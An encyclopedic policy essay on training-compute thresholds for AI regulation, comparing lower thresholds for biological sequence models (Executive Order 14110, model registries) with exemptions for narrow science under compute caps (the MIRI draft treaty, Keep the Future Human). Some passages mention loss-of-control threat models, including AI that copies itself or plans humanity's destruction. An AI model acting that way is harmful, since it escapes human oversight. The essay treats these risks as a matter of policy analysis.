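# Stricter and more lenient training-compute thresholds for domain-specific AI models

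## What a training-compute threshold is, and what counts as a domain-specific model

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law, draft treaty or policy proposal, above which training an AI model triggers a legal duty or a ban. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Governments have written such thresholds into their rules since 2023, mostly with general-purpose models in mind, especially the large language models behind chatbots.

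A smaller group of rules and proposals treats models for a single scientific field differently. Some set a lower threshold for these models because the field (in practice, biology) is dangerous. Others set a higher one or exempt them, on the view that narrow scientific models are useful and unlikely to become uncontrollable. Both positions depend on what training compute measures and how accurately.

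### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations used to train a model. This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal overview, compares training compute to the distance a car has covered.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the total on paper. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out the derivation. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training tunes. Its data comes in tokens, which are short pieces of text or, in a protein model, usually single amino acids. To process one token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), at a cost of roughly two operations per parameter.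 Training then works out how each parameter should change (the backward pass), which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The formula suits a dense transformer, the standard language-model design, which uses every parameter to process every token. For designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

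Qwen3-8B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. Its training compute can be estimated as 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This shortcut is fairly accurate for models of this kind. For Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ that Erben and colleagues report from a more detailed count.

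The other method calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the duration of training, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. That share is usually between 20% and 60% for language models. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because a developer can report chip-hours without revealing the model's design.

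The large numbers are also easier to understand as chip time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. Their estimate, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes 50% utilisation and a fast, low-precision number format. The other rows below scale this time in proportion to the FLOP total.

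| Training compute | Time on 16 H100 chips | H100 chips needed to finish in 73 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 2 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 16 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 160 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 years | 16,000 |

In the more common 16-bit format, the chips run at about half the speed, so the times in the table roughly double. At those speeds, a well-funded university group could train a model with 10²³ FLOP, but 10²⁶ FLOP requires an industrial data centre. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP in November 2026.

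There is no agreed rule on which operations count toward the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes counting only pre-training, the first and largest training run. Later adjustment of the model (fine-tuning) usually adds about 1% to the compute, and developers and their customers do it too often to re-measure the total each time. The EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning anyway, along with the generation of synthetic data. The choice matters for scientific models because a developer can make one by training a finished general model further on, say, protein sequences. If the base model's operations count, as they would under *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for limits on advanced AI, the resulting model may be far above a threshold that the added training alone would never approach.

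### Why regulators count compute

Regulators cannot observe in advance whether a model is dangerous, so they use training compute as a stand-in. Heim and Koessler give the fullest case for it. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts and knows it before release, so duties can apply while there is still time to act on them. The figure is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's code or data. It is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas one who tunes a model to score lower on a particular test loses little.

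A training-compute threshold is of little use unless compute is related to what a model can do. Evidence for that relationship comes from scaling laws, which are measured regularities that link a model's performance to its compute, size or data. They show that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. The relationship between lower error and useful or dangerous abilities is less regular. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes large differences in reasoning and in domain-specific question answering between models with similar compute.

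Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, to its training compute, release date and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the best models' performance, but it explained only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Much of the remaining variation was due to the developer's methods and the particular model.

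That study also compared models from the same developer, adjusting for release date. Those at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as those at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more compute. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gap widened to 186 times. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. If so, compute predicts ability in one subject less well than it predicts general ability, at least where developers have targeted that subject. These are all language models, though, so the same may not hold for a model trained only on proteins.

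The level of compute that matters also changes over time. The same study found that better shared methods alone cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods in its data. Models on both sides of a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year.

Heim and Koessler accept most of this. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but all three correlations are loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They conclude that a threshold should work as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine what precautions they need. This seems to be the right reading of the evidence for general-purpose models.

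One of their arguments is that a high threshold spares small developers, because compute tracks cost. This argument weakens as the threshold falls. They put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million in 2024, assuming an optimistic rental rate and excluding staff and failed experiments. At the same rate, 10²³ operations would cost about $70,000, which many laboratories can afford.

### Reporting, approval and prohibition

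The consequences of crossing a threshold differ a great deal, and arguments about where to put the line often go wrong by ignoring this.

The mildest requirement is a duty to report. The developer tells an authority about the model, or publishes information about its risks, and may go on training. American rules are almost all of this type. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill that passed in Illinois in 2026 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they require safety plans, transparency reports and incident reporting for such models. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ and adds duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking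 only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

Prior approval goes further, because the developer may not begin until an authority agrees. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require it for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer's government would provide the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to consent in writing.

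The same draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold of this sort is a compute cap. It prohibits training on the basis of compute alone, without any test of the model, which is the use of compute that Heim and Koessler advise against. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing afterwards is too late for someone who thinks a single training run could end in disaster. Someone who mainly fears misuse has less reason to insist on a cap, because a developer can test a finished model and decide not to release it.

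Proposals for international agreements set widely different training-compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. Their prohibitions begin at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of the four include licensing or monitoring, which begins at 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP.

The harm from a badly placed threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. If a harmless weather model crosses a reporting threshold, its developers lose some time to paperwork. An approval rule may delay them by months, and a cap prevents them from training the model at all. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model goes unreported under a reporting rule or gets trained despite a cap. Heim and Koessler conclude that stricter requirements should, other things equal, have higher thresholds.

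### Models for one field

A domain-specific model is trained for tasks in one field. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and GNoME are examples, and none of them can write a letter or debug a program. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. GraphCast forecasts the world's weather up to ten days ahead from the recent state of the atmosphere. In materials science, GNoME predicts whether a proposed crystal would be stable.

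A general-purpose model performs a wide range of unrelated tasks, and large language models are the standard case. The AI Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Whether a model is general-purpose does not depend on its size. Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, took about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP to train by the *ÜberWeb* estimate, and a developer could use more than that to train a protein model. Still, narrow models have tended to need less compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observed that specialised systems have shown impressive abilities on far less compute than frontier systems use, and listed dangerous models of this kind among the limits of governing AI through compute.

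Biological sequence models, which are trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences, process their data much as a language model processes text. Heim and Koessler class one of them, the protein model ESM3, with large language models rather than with single-task tools such as AlphaFold 2. Chemical language models similarly process molecules written as strings of characters, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) estimates their compute with the same factor of six.

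The formula is less reliable for the others. Erben and colleagues warn that image models apply the same parameters repeatedly to different parts of a picture, so the amount of computation depends on the picture's size as well as the parameter count. GraphCast similarly reuses its parameters across the surface of the globe. A regulator who multiplied its parameters by the number of training examples could greatly underestimate its training compute, and would do better to ask for chip-hours.

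A regime's general line is the threshold it applies to models with no special status. A regime could hold domain-specific models to a lower threshold, a higher one, or none at all. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office, set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its reporting duty began at 10²³ operations for those models and 10²⁶ for others. The draft by Scher and colleagues is more lenient towards some domain-specific models, and would let a technical body authorise training above the 10²⁴ cap for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

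The order also identified models by their training data, while the draft treaty identifies them by their purpose. A protein model for drug discovery could fit both descriptions. The order's general threshold, 10²⁶, is 100 times the treaty's, 10²⁴. Most scientific models come nowhere near 10²⁶, so an exemption from a reporting threshold at that level would make little difference to them. Under a 10²⁴ cap, an exemption could determine whether a large scientific model gets built.

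Heim and Koessler suggest checking two things before giving a field its own threshold. The first is whether scaling laws hold in that field, since a compute threshold makes sense only if more compute means more risk. The second is how many developers the threshold would cover, because a threshold that every laboratory could reach may be impossible to administer. They were unsure whether biology met either condition.

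## The case for lower thresholds in hazardous domains

Supporters of a lower threshold look first at what a model learns, then at how much compute its training used. A large language model trains mostly on text unrelated to biology, while a biological sequence model trains almost entirely on biological data. If skill in a subject depends on the compute used to learn that subject, the specialised model can reach a given level of skill with far less total compute. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary chatbots would then miss it.

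### Why a single threshold could miss a dangerous model

A thousandfold difference between a general threshold and a domain-specific one is less extreme than it looks. In a dense transformer, training compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, so a subject's share of the data is also its share of the compute. If a general model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and biological sequences make up a thousandth of its data, it uses 10²³ FLOP on those sequences. A model trained only on biological sequences would match that with a total of 10²³ FLOP. This estimate leaves out whatever the general model learns about biology from textbooks and papers, and no regulator has published a derivation along these lines.

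Language models and biological models may also be dangerous in different ways. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says that language models mainly increase the number of people who could carry out a biological attack, whereas some biological models could also increase the maximum harm an attack could do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar distinction between chatbots, which might help someone gather information and plan, and biological design tools, which might help create new agents or get known ones past the screening of DNA orders. If this is right, a threshold chosen for chatbots is a poor guide to when design tools become dangerous.

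A compute threshold also lets a government learn of a dangerous model before its release, in time to act on it. Early notice matters in biology because biologists usually publish their models, and nobody can recall a model after others have copied it. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey of nearly a hundred such models, found that developers had made the great majority free to download.

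The consequences of error also favour a low threshold, provided that crossing it triggers only a duty to report. Needless paperwork does far less harm than missing a model that could, in the worst case, contribute to a pandemic, so the threshold could be worth having even if almost every model above it turned out to be harmless.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States put this reasoning into a rule in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.2(b) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Because of the word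 "primarily", the lower threshold did not apply to general models trained with a large minority of such data.

Section 4.2(a) listed what companies had to tell the government, on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, including the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how the company protected them;
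- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to share results only from tests it had already run. The relevant subjects included whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, whether it could find software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. Section 4.2(a) did not require a company to seek permission or meet a safety standard.

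The biology threshold fitted awkwardly into the rest of the order. The reporting duty was for companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. A protein model fits that definition poorly, but Section 4.2(b) applied the duty to "any model" above either threshold, so the drafters evidently meant to include specialised models. The duty also fell on "companies", although universities and non-profit institutes train many biological models. A neighbouring provision on computing clusters also named individuals and other organisations.

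Another provision covered foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services. It was meant to prevent cyberattacks, and its interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, with no lower threshold for biology. A foreign group could have rented American chips to train a protein model with 10²⁴ operations without triggering the provision.

The order gives no reason for choosing 10²³, and it set that threshold before the studies that might have supplied one were done. It told the Department of Homeland Security to report on which types of AI model presented chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and the Defense Department to pay for a National Academies study that covered generative models trained on biological data. Setting the threshold first is defensible for an interim reporting duty, since reports are one way to gather evidence, but later proposals cannot cite the number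 as an official finding about risk.

The order was in force for less than fifteen months, until its revocation in January 2025.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The Commerce Department had begun to carry out the order before then. In January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing potential dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a standing rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would require developers to notify the bureau every quarter of qualifying training runs, including any planned for the next six months, and to answer its follow-up questions within 30 days.

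The proposed regulation applies to "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations" and sets no lower threshold for biology or any other field. In the explanation printed before the regulation, the bureau stated that it intended to deal with biological sequence models above 10²³ operations in a separate survey, so it had not abandoned the biology threshold. The notice gives no reason for the split and no date for the survey.

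One plausible reason is the burden on small organisations. American agencies must consider whether a new rule would significantly affect them, and the bureau certified that this one would not, because only organisations with vast computing power could cross the thresholds. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies did so, all well-resourced technology firms. It could hardly have said the same of a threshold of 10²³, which a training run costing about $70,000 at 2024 prices would reach. The proposed rule also defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres. That would have closed the gap in the order's wording but brought in the organisations least used to such reporting.

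The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The executive order behind the rule was revoked two months later.

### Models above the biology threshold

When Epoch AI examined the order's effect in early 2024, it named one biological sequence model above the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained this protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The training run used 768 Nvidia A100 chips between January and June 2023 and took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

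The order could do little about xTrimoPGLM-100B, the first model known to have crossed its threshold. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about American industry, and the proposed rule covered only American citizens, residents and organisations, along with anyone located in the United States.

Larger models followed. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, presents a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and compares its training compute with that of earlier models. The table shows the paper's estimates alongside the order's two thresholds.

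| Model | Finished or released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²³ | Further growth needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 (DNA, 7 billion parameters) | 2024 | 1.26 × 10²² | 0.13 | 7,900-fold |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (protein) | June 2023 | 6.0 × 10²³ | 6 | 170-fold |
| ESM3 (protein, 98 billion parameters) | June 2024 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 93-fold |
| Evo 2 (DNA, 40 billion parameters) | February 2025 | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 22 | 44-fold |

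These totals depend somewhat on what one counts. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token reproduces the published figure for Evo 2. For ESM3, applying it to the 771 billion tokens that Brixi and colleagues list gives only 4.5 × 10²³ operations, less than half the stated total, probably because the model was trained on its data more than once. Both figures for ESM3 are well above 10²³.

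Of the three models above the threshold, only ESM3 was both American and released while the order was in force. Evo 2 appeared the month after the order was revoked, but its training run may have been reportable earlier because the reporting duty covered ongoing and planned training. A general threshold of 10²⁶ alone would have covered none of the three, as the argument for a lower threshold predicts. This shows that the two thresholds select different models, but not that the models selected are dangerous.

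The Commerce Department noted in the Federal Register that 10²⁶ exceeded the compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so the general threshold was meant to cover future models. One existing biological model already exceeded the biology threshold, and a dozen more were close to it. Part of the thousandfold gap between the two thresholds reflects how small biological models were in 2023.

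Epoch AI plotted 46 biological sequence models from 2018 to 2023 and found that their training compute had increased by 8 to 10 times a year on average, about as fast as for language models. At that rate, a developer whose largest model took 10²² FLOP would reach 10²³ in roughly a year. The richest developers could probably afford this, since companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind regularly used ten or a hundred times as much compute on models for other purposes. These findings favoured setting a threshold before models of concern had been built.

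The largest biological models have since grown more slowly than Epoch AI's trend. Between June 2023 and February 2025, the record for training compute rose from 6 × 10²³ to 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a fourfold increase in 20 months, while the trend would have implied more than thirtyfold. The trend is an average over models of all sizes, so it may not predict the largest one, and the slower rate is based on only three models. But a government that expected biological models to approach 10²⁶ operations by the middle of the decade would have been wrong. At the slower rate of about 2.2 times a year, a successor to Evo 2 would take almost five years to reach that level. This strengthens the case against relying on the general threshold alone, but makes the matter look less urgent.

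### Other versions of the proposal

Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, argued for lower thresholds before a Canadian parliamentary committee. Harris said of AI systems trained on biological sequences that "they will learn for less computational power how to make a bioweapon", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. As evidence, Harris noted that the American order already had a lower threshold for such systems. Harris also advised the committee to let regulators set the number instead of fixing it in the statute, because better algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. The American order had similarly made its figures provisional.

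The widest extension of the idea comes from McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, who propose that governments keep a register of advanced models. In their example, a developer would have to register a model before public release if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or exceeded separate limits on training data or model size. The compute threshold falls to 10²³ for models trained primarily on data about any of five subjects:

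- nuclear and radiological technology or weapons;
- chemical weapons, or the effects of chemicals on people;
- biological sequences, biological weapons or biological design tools;
- cybersecurity or cyberattacks;
- the ability of an AI system to copy, adapt or improve itself.

McKernon and colleagues would rather test models for dangerous abilities directly, but they considered the tests available in 2024 inadequate and used compute as a substitute. They cite the executive order for the figure of 10²³ and apply that figure unchanged to all five subjects. There is no obvious reason why the same amount of compute should mark the start of danger in protein design, nuclear engineering and computer hacking. Harris's testimony also referred to the order, so the apparent agreement on 10²³ comes from a single document that does not explain its number.

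A further difficulty is that in cybersecurity, a rule meant for specialised models could become a rule for nearly everyone, because writing software and attacking it draw on much the same skills. The lower threshold in this proposal also covers any model that someone has shown to make work in a listed field easier for newcomers, whatever its training data, and many general-purpose models are above 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-8B, which is small by current standards, took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and one convincing demonstration that it helped beginners break into computers would put it on the register. Biological sequences, by contrast, are easier to separate from other training data.

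In a U.S. Senate letter (2024), Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a federal framework to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from AI. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Naming those four fields ensured that the framework would include very large specialised models, but it did not lower the threshold for them. The letter's summary of the executive order mentions only the 10²⁶ figure.

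The framework would not have covered any biological model in the table above, and Evo 2 would have needed 44 times its actual compute to qualify. But the senators were asking for much more than reports, since developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training, build in safeguards and obtain a licence before release. Heim and Koessler's advice to set higher thresholds for stricter duties would support their choice of a high threshold. The letter is evidence that lawmakers shared the worry about hazardous fields, but it only weakly supports lowering the threshold to address it.

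In *Science* in August 2024, a group of biosecurity researchers proposed a trigger based on training data rather than compute. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports that they wanted governments to evaluate models before release if the training data included large amounts of biological data or especially sensitive data. The amount of data is closely related to compute, but a trigger based on sensitivity could catch a small model that any compute threshold would miss.

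### What the argument has to assume

If a government sets thresholds of 10²³ FLOP for biological models and 10²⁶ FLOP for general ones so that the same duty begins at the same level of hazard, it assumes that a unit of compute is about a thousand times more hazardous in biology than in general. Nobody has measured this. A weaker claim is enough to justify a reporting rule, that some biological models far below 10²⁶ FLOP are hazardous enough to be worth knowing about. Hopkins defends a similar claim, arguing that the data behind models such as Evo 2 and ESM3 may give them more worrying biological abilities than larger frontier models have. This is uncertain for Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Brixi and colleagues report that its attempts to produce proteins from human viruses were then close to random, although its training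 had already used over 10²⁴ FLOP. Hazard per unit of compute evidently depends on which sequences a model is trained on, and the label "biological sequence data" covers many kinds.

Hazard must also increase with compute, a condition Heim and Koessler set for giving any field its own threshold. Developers have reported that useful abilities increase with compute. Biohub's announcement of the model, *ESM3*, compares versions with between 1.4 billion and 98 billion parameters. The larger versions solved harder problems in designing proteins, where certain amino acids far apart along the chain had to end up close together at specified positions. Epoch AI notes that xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed a smaller protein model, ESM2-15B, on most benchmark tasks. Neither comparison measured the ability to cause harm, and researchers dispute whether that ability also grows with compute. If it does not,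 the trigger proposed in *Science*, based on how sensitive the data is, would make more sense than a compute threshold.

The rule also has to apply to few enough developers that officials can read their reports. It did in early 2024, when there was one known model above 10²³, and that may have continued for a while, since Hopkins thought in 2025 that only a very small number of biological models deserved a government evaluation. If the threshold stays fixed, it will cover more developers each year as chips get cheaper. The order let the Commerce Department raise the figure. Raising it keeps the number of reports manageable but exempts models that were thought worth reporting a few years earlier and have not become any safer.

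Finally, the reporting duty has to take little work. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. Even split among the maximum of 15 companies, that is more than 330 hours each, or about two months of full-time work for one person. This would be a much heavier burden for a university group of five or six researchers than for a large technology company. Some of the questions would also suit such a group badly, since a group that intends to publish its model weights has little to say about how it will guard them. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reporting too onerous even for large AI companies and proposed updates twice a year, drawn mostly from information that developers already have. A short form of this kind seems a better fit for a threshold as low as 10²³. Prior approval or a cap at that level would have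 delayed or stopped the work on ESM3 and Evo 2.

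## The case for higher thresholds or exemptions for narrow science

A compute cap low enough to stop a dangerous general-purpose model would also stop some scientific ones. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped ESM3 and Evo 2. The people who have drafted such caps would rather spare narrow science because their main concern is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests and nobody can stop it. They see very little of that risk in models that forecast rain or predict protein shapes.

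### What a cap is for

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives the reasoning in *Keep the Future Human* (current version March 2025), where he bases it on three properties of AI systems. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long or complex tasks with little human oversight. Generality is breadth, including the ability to do things the developer never trained the system for. Intelligence here means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. Many useful products have only one or two of these. Aguirre argues on the essay's website that nobody should build systems with high levels of all three until someone can guarantee that they are secure.

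The argument for more lenient limits on scientific models is that more compute makes a general model better at many things, including planning and writing software, but makes a weather model better only at predicting weather. If a regulator holds the weather model to the general cap, the public loses better forecasts and is no safer from uncontrollable AI. Aguirre compares controllable AI to a chainsaw and uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger. Controllable AI can still injure people, as chainsaws do, but a cap meant for uncontrollable AI doesn't prevent those injuries.

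Aguirre also thinks narrow tools could deliver most of what people hope to get from advanced AI. The chapter *Engineering the future* in Keep The Future Human uses medicine as its main example, arguing that existing biologists, chemists and medical researchers could make the discoveries themselves if they had powerful tools. Aguirre admits that some cures would arrive later than with superhuman AI, and calls this a serious drawback. He accepts the delay because people could still build stronger systems once someone has shown them to be safe, whereas nobody could reverse a catastrophe. Some patients would die waiting for those cures, so the case for good narrow tools grows stronger the longer a cap is supposed to last.

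The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might last for decades, and a ban on superintelligence that also held back medicine for that long would presumably be harder to keep in force. They modelled the treaty's preamble on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms that all its members should share in the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Scientific work could also employ the AI researchers whom the treaty would put out of a job. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful employment, and work on large scientific models seems an obvious equivalent.

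### The MIRI draft agreement

Article IV of that draft caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²², but it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP for any AI system that already exists when the agreement takes force. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so governments could not stop people from using them but could stop large modifications. A laboratory that trained an existing language model further on protein data would therefore reach the ban at a tenth of the compute allowed to one that started from scratch.

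Exemptions matter in this draft because the general threshold is so low. Scher and colleagues do not know how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and they think nobody else does either. They think a threshold that is too high could lead to human extinction, while one that is too low would only sacrifice useful models. They expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe, given the algorithms of 2025. That was a little below the state of the art at the time. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

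That gap is meant partly to absorb better algorithms. By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and today's 10²⁶ runs after a little over four. A single invention can also outpace the trend. The transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The draft agreement therefore bans research into more efficient training, but some progress would come before the agreement took effect, and some might continue in secret.

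Scher and colleagues also argue for stopping early because a dangerous model is hard to contain once it exists. Governments would then have to control who runs the model as well as who trains new ones, which would require more intrusive inspection.

The draft also directs governments to presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Read literally, this would apply to the developer of an unauthorised weather model above 10²⁴ FLOP, so narrow scientific models above the cap need an explicit exemption.

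The treaty's technical body would grant exemptions, but either member of its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, could veto them. In a different version of Article IV on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, an exemption needs a two-thirds vote of the council, and the agency's Director-General has to judge the activity safe. The activities named are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. On a council of two, either member could block an exemption under both procedures. On a larger council, one country could still veto an exemption under the first version but could be outvoted under the second.

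An exemption on the website's terms can either allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The presumption could help more laboratories, because more scientific models fall in that range than above it. The website's version also gives laboratories without an exemption some protection against delay, because 30 days without a reply from the agency counts as approval unless the agency gives notice that it is extending the period.

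Both versions grant exemptions according to a model's purpose, which is only a rough indication of how general the model is. A language model that answers doctors' questions on any subject is medical technology but is about as general as any other chatbot. A self-driving car has a narrow task but acts on its own. Officials would have to consider each project's design as well as its stated purpose, and the wording gives them enough discretion to do so.

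Besides staying under the cap, training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check them for new methods. Some scientific models depend on designs that suit molecules or the atmosphere better than a standard language model does. For a field that relies on inventing such designs, the approved list might be more restrictive than the cap.

### Tiers, liability and a higher cap

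Aguirre's general threshold is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and duties below it depend on a system's properties. Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* divide AI systems into five risk tiers. Several tiers require a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of serious harm is below an agreed level.

| Tier | Systems in it | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
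| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | None | Depend on risk and use; may include a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limits on risk, plus requirements such as a permanent off-switch |
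| RT-4 | Any model above 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The definitions put AlphaFold in RT-1, which imposes no duties before training. Aguirre cites it as an example of strong intelligence, because it performs at expert level on its own task, but without strong generality. It takes no actions in the world, so it is also not autonomous. OpenAI's GPT-4 belongs in the same tier because Aguirre counts it as general but neither autonomous nor expert.

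A scientific model can move up a tier without becoming broader. If developers connected a protein model to a robotic laboratory and let it choose and run its own experiments, it would be strong in autonomy as well as intelligence, and they would have to register it.

RT-1 imposes no training duties, but large training runs in that tier could still have to be registered. In a separate example of how the United States might introduce the cap, Aguirre would have companies register every AI training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, with no exception for narrow systems. Evo 2's training run was below that level.

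Aguirre's liability rules also favour narrow systems. Anyone who trained or operated a highly general, capable and autonomous system would have to pay for the harm it caused, even if they had not been careless (strict liability). A victim could recover the full amount from any one of those responsible (joint and several liability). Safe harbours would return developers to the ordinary rules, which in the United States generally require a victim to prove fault. One safe harbour covers narrow AI, meaning systems that developers specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. Others cover weak systems, passive systems, systems with a guarantee of safety, and systems below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps.

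For most scientific models, the safe harbour for narrow AI would be harder to use than the one based on compute, though both offer the same protection. To claim the first, a developer would have to prepare a safety case and persuade an agency or accredited auditor to approve it. The second would require only credible estimates of the model's total training compute and maximum running speed. If the training threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, Evo 2 would be well below it, and its developers would not need to prove that it was narrow.

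Developers of narrow systems get lighter duties below the cap, but they are not exempt from the cap itself. RT-4 covers "any model" above 10²⁷ FLOP, and the pause that Aguirre proposes as a first step also applies to any training run that might exceed that figure. The ban would stop a protein model of that size as well as a chatbot until governments agreed to raise the limit.

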